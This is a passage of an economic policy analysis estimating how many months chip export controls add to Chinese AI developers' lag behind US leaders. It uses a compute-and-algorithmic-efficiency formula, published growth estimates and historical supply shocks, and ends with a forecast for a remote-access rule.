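The Thai floods are the closest match for a ban on finished AI chips. Hard drives, like AI chips, keep working for years, so buyers who couldn't get new drives still had their old ones, and their storage grew more slowly but didn't shrink. Backblaze also made do with drives it wouldn't normally have bought, much as Chinese developers made do with the H20. The Albuquerque fire resembles a ban in a way the floods don't, because a rival buyer got the chips.

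Car microcontrollers are a worse match for AI chips. A carmaker uses them up with every car it builds, so its output falls as soon as its stock runs out. The 2011 and 2021 shortages are therefore a better guide to controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei uses up with every AI chip it makes, than to controls on AI chips.

No accident closely resembles a ban on tools, because a ban leaves a fab's existing machines working. Output may not fall at first, and the loss appears later, when the fab tries to expand or make more advanced chips. The closest case is Renesas's Naka fab in 2021, where the damaged line couldn't reach full capacity until one polishing machine arrived ten weeks after the fire. Renesas could buy that machine, but a Chinese fab may have to wait until a Chinese company learns to build one. South Korea's slow progress with photoresist is a better guide to how long that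 could take than any fire.

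## Turning a loss of chips into a forecast of AI delay

The cases show how much supply a buyer might lose and for how long. A forecast of how far an AI developer would fall behind also depends on how much chips matter to the quality of its models. A simple formula suggests that a developer with a quarter of the leader's computing power will be about five months behind if it can copy the leader's methods, and about a year behind if it has to invent its own.

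### Effective compute and the lag formula

Developers improve their models by using more computing power and by finding methods that need less of it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching AlexNet, a famous image classifier from 2012, took 44 times fewer operations in 2019 than it had in 2012. They also observed that hardware and algorithmic gains multiply. With four times the computing power and methods that are six times as efficient, a developer can train a model that would once have needed 24 times the computing power. Forecasters call this product effective compute:

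effective compute = computing power × efficiency of the algorithms

"Algorithms" is a loose term here, because Epoch AI counts better training data as part of the same progress.

Suppose the leader's effective compute grows G-fold every year and a follower always has 1/R as much. If equal effective compute produces equally capable models, the follower reaches the leader's present level once growth has made up for the factor of R. The capability lag, L, is the number of years this takes:

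G^L = R, so L = ln R / ln G

If computing power grows fourfold and algorithms become six times as efficient each year, G is 24. A follower with a quarter of the leader's effective compute (R = 4) is 1.386 / 3.178 = 0.44 years behind, or about five months. With a tenth (R = 10), it is about nine months behind. Each time the follower's share halves, the lag grows by 2.6 months, so even a drastic loss of chips produces a fairly short lag.

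If algorithms stopped improving and only computing power grew, G would be 4, and the follower with a quarter of the leader's compute would be 12 months behind. Slower progress lengthens the lag because the follower needs more time to make up the same fourfold difference in compute.

### One-off losses and growing gaps

The lag also depends on whether a control takes chips away once or keeps the follower from adding more. The leader's computing power doubles in six months, so if the follower's stops growing for that long, R is 2 and the lag is 2.6 months, provided the follower still gets the new algorithms. If it gets neither new chips nor new algorithms, it makes no progress and ends up six months behind.

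The table assumes that the leader and the follower start at the same level, that the leader's computing power grows fourfold a year, and that the follower gets every improvement in algorithms.

| What happens to the follower's computing power | Months behind after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops growing for six months, then grows as before | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Drops to a quarter of the leader's and stays at a quarter | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
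| Halves relative to the leader's every year | 2.6 | 5.2 | 7.9 |
| Stops growing for good | 5.2 | 10.5 | 15.7 |
| Stops growing for good, after six months of growth from stock | 2.6 | 7.9 | 13.1 |

A stockpile postpones the start of the lag, as the last row shows, but it has to be very large. To keep growing fourfold a year for six months after a ban, a developer needs as many spare chips as it already uses. To do so for a full year, it needs three times as many as it already uses. Neon was easier to stockpile in this respect, because a fab's use of it hardly grows from month to month.

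The lag can't grow by more than a month per month, because a developer keeps the models it has already trained. So a forecast that a new rule will put China two years behind by next summer can be right only if China is already more than a year behind.

### How fast computing power is growing

Fourfold growth a year is a reasonable round number for computing power, but the estimates measure different things. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computing power used to train the leading language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. Juniewicz and You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5 times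 a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will eventually slow to the same rate.

The leading AI companies' computing power is growing faster than the world's. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, and that OpenAI's spending triples each year. A dollar also buys about 49% more chip performance every year. If both companies get the same improvement, Anthropic's computing power is growing about sixfold a year and OpenAI's four- to fivefold. Epoch AI points out that this can't last, because the companies are taking a growing share of the world's chips, and chip production will eventually limit their growth.

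### How fast algorithms are improving

The sixfold figure for algorithms comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined scores from 38 tests to put 179 models on one scale of ability. They then compared models of different sizes that Meta had built from the same recipe, which shows how much ability extra computing power buys when the algorithms stay the same. Their formula is:

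ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much computing power helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. Because computing power and algorithms improve at the same time, comparing models built with the same recipe helps separate their effects. On average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The computing power needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, every year.

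This estimate is very uncertain, because only three families of Meta's models had enough data to measure k. It ranges from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the most efficient algorithms instead of the most capable ones, they estimated a factor of 9 a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

The lag formula is still useful with a range that wide because it uses logarithms. When computing power grows fourfold a year, a follower with a quarter of the leader's effective compute is 12 months behind if algorithms don't improve and 3 months behind if they improve 50-fold a year.

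We can also calculate the delay from the same data without an estimate of growth in computing power. The leading models gained 0.55 units of ability a year. A fourfold advantage in computing power adds 0.168 × ln 4 = 0.23 units, which the leading models gain in about five months. This calculation uses the same uncertain k, so it isn't an independent check, but it suggests that G = 24 is consistent with how fast models have improved.

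Other estimates are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the improvement at 16 to 60 times a year for developers trying to match an ability that someone else has already reached, which is the right thing to measure for a follower. However, the result relies heavily on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers seem to have used far more computing power than they needed, making later models look extremely efficient by comparison. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that common estimates of training efficiency, closer to 3 times a year, are also misleading.

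| Growth in computing power | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | G | Lag if R = 4 | Lag if R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | 4 | 12 months | 20 months |
| 3.3 | 3 | 10 | 7.3 months | 12 months |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 5.2 months | 8.7 months |
| 5 | 9 | 45 | 4.4 months | 7.3 months |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 3.8 months | 6.3 months |

### Smaller training runs and faster progress

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that algorithms matter more than most people had assumed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of those models were the best in the world when they came out, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The very strongest models could still have used more, since Kaplan's disclosure covers only most of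 the 2026 models.

A Chinese developer could manage a training run of that size. Several Chinese internet companies had each received about ten thousand H200s by November 2026. An H200 can do 1,979 trillion operations a second, and if it averages 30% of that in practice, ten thousand of them would finish 10^26 operations in a little over six months. Chip controls therefore can't stop these companies from training a model as large as most of Anthropic's, though they can make the training slow and leave few chips for anything else. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took the disclosure as bad news for any plan to slow the spread of AI by monitoring large computing clusters.

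Progress has also sped up since Ho and colleagues collected their data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, mostly because AI now helps with the research. Outsiders can't check this estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

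If the leader's progress has doubled in speed, the effect on the lag depends on who gets the new methods. Ability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so doubling the speed squares G, from 24 to 576. A follower with a quarter of the leader's computing power and all of its methods would then be 2.6 months behind. But if the leader kept the extra gains and the follower kept improving at the old rate, the follower would fall another six months behind every year.

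### Experiments also need chips

The formula assumes that followers get algorithms without having to discover them. They can get some by reading papers, hiring people and distilling other companies' models, but they have to discover the rest through experiments, which take chips. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though he credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in ability.

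Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that the company would also have bought more chips to test the extra ideas, and that counting those chips reduces AI's share to under half.

In this model, a follower with as many researchers as the leader but a quarter of the chips progresses at 54% of the leader's speed. If it learned nothing from anyone else, its algorithms would become 2.6 times as efficient each year instead of 6 times, and it would fall another 3.1 months behind every year.

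The model uses an elasticity of substitution of one, which assumes that researchers can make up for missing chips fairly well. Carvalho and colleagues estimated a similar elasticity, 1.18, for Japanese firms over a year. Boehm and colleagues found an elasticity of only 0.20 in the first six months after the Tohoku earthquake. With that figure, the follower's research would run at about 30% of the leader's speed, and the follower would lose 4.7 months a year. I expect the true elasticity to be closer to one than to 0.20, because researchers can probably switch to experiments that need fewer chips more easily than a car factory can do without a part.

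*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) goes further and treats algorithmic progress as a product of investment in computing power. It concludes that AI's ability to do long tasks improves in proportion to growth in computing power. If that also holds for a single developer that can't learn from others, the follower with a quarter of the leader's chips is 12 months behind, the same delay as if algorithms didn't improve at all. Its shortage of chips holds back both its training and its algorithms, so fast algorithmic progress no longer helps it catch up.

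Even freely available algorithms may help a follower less. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help large training runs more than small ones. In his invented example, one technique multiplies efficiency by 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by 4 at 10^25. If the benefit rises steadily in between, a follower with a quarter of the computing power gets about 14% less efficiency from this technique and falls another half a month behind. A few such techniques would together add a noticeable delay.

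### Why a six-week delay costs a few days

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text, by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect this to postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks their forecasting model slightly underestimates that postponement.

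The effect is so small because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff can spend the six weeks running experiments, and what they learn improves the delayed model. With algorithms improving sixfold a year, six weeks of research makes the same chips about 23% more productive. The company mainly loses six weeks of help from the new model. A loss of two to three days out of 42 implies that this help would have sped up research by only 5–7% during that time.

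Lifland also considers a 14-day wait before a company may use each new model in its research. If a company kept this up, the forecasters expect it to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait has a much larger effect than the six-week delay because it applies to every model and slows the research that produces the next one.

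An export control that only postponed one large training run would achieve little. The remote-access rule should have a larger effect, because Chinese developers can use rented chips for experiments as well as large training runs.

### Serving users

Diffusion also means getting a model to the people who want to use it, and a loss of chips hurts this much more than it hurts ability. A developer with a tenth of the leader's chips may be only nine months behind in ability, but it can serve only about a tenth as many users with a model of the same size, because the number of users it can serve is proportional to its chips rather than to their logarithm.

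In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li estimates that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. At the 4.6-fold rate, a country with a tenth of the leader's capacity would need 18 months to reach the leader's present level, twice as long as its lag in AI ability. More efficient models would shorten both lags.

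Running models also depends on how fast a chip can read its memory, which is a weakness of Chinese chips. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's B200 has almost twice the memory bandwidth of Huawei's Ascend 910C, and that the bandwidth of Chinese chips improved by about 24% a year from 2017 to 2025. At that pace, Chinese chips would take roughly three years to match the B200, and Nvidia would have released faster chips by then.

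### Downloading instead of training

A country that can't train a good model can often download one, because some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with enough chips can then run those models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. By the formula, a country with a hundredth of the leader's effective compute would be 17 months behind, but if it downloaded GLM-5.3, it would be about seven months behind on cyber tasks.

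GLM-5.3 comes from the Chinese company Z.AI, so controls on China could also slow the spread of AI to other countries. The controls might backfire on this point if American companies released more weights to compete, or if a Chinese developer short of chips relied more on other developers' weights.

### Testing the formula on the United States and China

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. That makes R about 7.2. With G at 24, the formula gives a lag of 7.5 months, close to the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI has measured between American and Chinese models.

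Some of that agreement is luck. Chinese developers rent chips abroad, which lowers the true R, and American companies hold back their strongest models, which hides part of the lag. Also, no single developer can use its country's entire total. The test is more useful for ruling out the possibility that Chinese developers learn nothing from anyone else. If that were true, Whitfill and colleagues' approach would put them 17 months behind, longer than any lag Epoch AI has recorded. So they must be getting a good deal of the leaders' algorithmic progress.

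The controls are responsible for only part of the 7.5 months. China accounted for about a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in the year the controls began. If it had received a fifth of the world's AI computing power without the controls, and the United States had received 62%, R would have been 3.1. The controls would then have added ln(7.2 / 3.1) / ln 24 = 0.27 years, or about three months, by raising R to 7.2. Nobody knows how much China would have bought, but a delay of a year would require assuming a much larger share for China.

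### The record of published forecasts

Few forecasts specify how many months a chip control will add to the gap and by when, and none seems to have reached its target date. The table therefore includes forecasts of the formula's inputs.

| Forecast | When made | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models keep improving at their earlier rate (reconstructed by Ho and colleagues) | As of September 2024 | Slightly too low a year later |
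| Huawei makes at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025 (head of the US export control bureau) | June 2025 | No reliable count |
| Huawei makes about 800,000 (SemiAnalysis) | Later in 2025 | No reliable count |
| Chinese models fall up to nine months behind | 2026 | Not settled |
| Moonshot takes a year or more between major models if it loses all its overseas computing | November 2026 | Not due |
| A six-week training delay costs two to three days (AI Futures Project) | December 2026 | Nobody can observe it directly |

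The one clear error was an underestimate of progress, and there has been another underestimate since. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on Epoch AI's index in November 2026 than the earlier trend for reasoning models implied. People who extrapolate the frontier have tended to set G too low, and so to overestimate the lag from a given shortage of chips. A low G could just as well make them miss a growing gap if the extra progress stays inside American companies.

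### A forecast for the remote-access rule

Suppose the United States strictly enforces the remote-access rule from February 2027, when the grace period for existing customers ends, and Beijing keeps blocking most imports of Nvidia's chips. The table gives my estimate of how much this would add to the Chinese lag by February 2028. The inputs are my guesses, informed by the cases.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
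|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power Chinese developers lose at first | A third (R × 1.5) | Half (R × 2) | Two-thirds (R × 3) |
| Further change in R over the year | None | × 1.5 | × 2 |
| Effect of algorithms that don't reach them | None | None | × 2 |
| Total change in R | × 1.5 | × 3 | × 12 |
| G | 45 | 24 | 24 |
| Added lag | 1.3 months | 4.1 months | 9.4 months |

Starting from the average lag of seven months, that would leave Chinese models 8 to 16 months behind, with a middle estimate of 11. The middle estimate adds four months, close to the three that Moonshot's slower release schedule would imply.

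The initial loss is the hardest input to estimate, because there is no reliable figure for how much computing power Chinese developers rent. Japan's controls on South Korea suggest that the text of a rule is a poor guide to the size of the loss. The loss may also take months to show, since developers can keep using the chips they own and finish models they have already started.

Whether R keeps growing depends on how quickly Huawei and its suppliers can expand. South Korea's slow progress with photoresist and Naka's ten-week wait for a polishing machine are reasons to expect little relief within a year. But by early 2025 Huawei had doubled its yield in about a year, and South Korean chipmakers replaced their acid supply within months because other producers already existed.

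The accidental shocks provide almost no evidence about algorithms, which, unlike microcontrollers, can be downloaded. The best evidence is that Chinese developers have stayed closer to the frontier than their share of chips would allow if they worked alone. The high case assumes that American companies keep half of a sixfold yearly algorithmic gain to themselves by publishing less and blocking distillation. If AI is also doubling the speed of their research and they keep that speedup to themselves, even the high case could be too low, though the added lag couldn't exceed the 12 months that will have passed.

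All three cases assume that the remote-access rule lasts, but it could end in a deal between governments, as Japan's and China's restrictions did. If that happens by the summer of 2027, the low case is the best guide.
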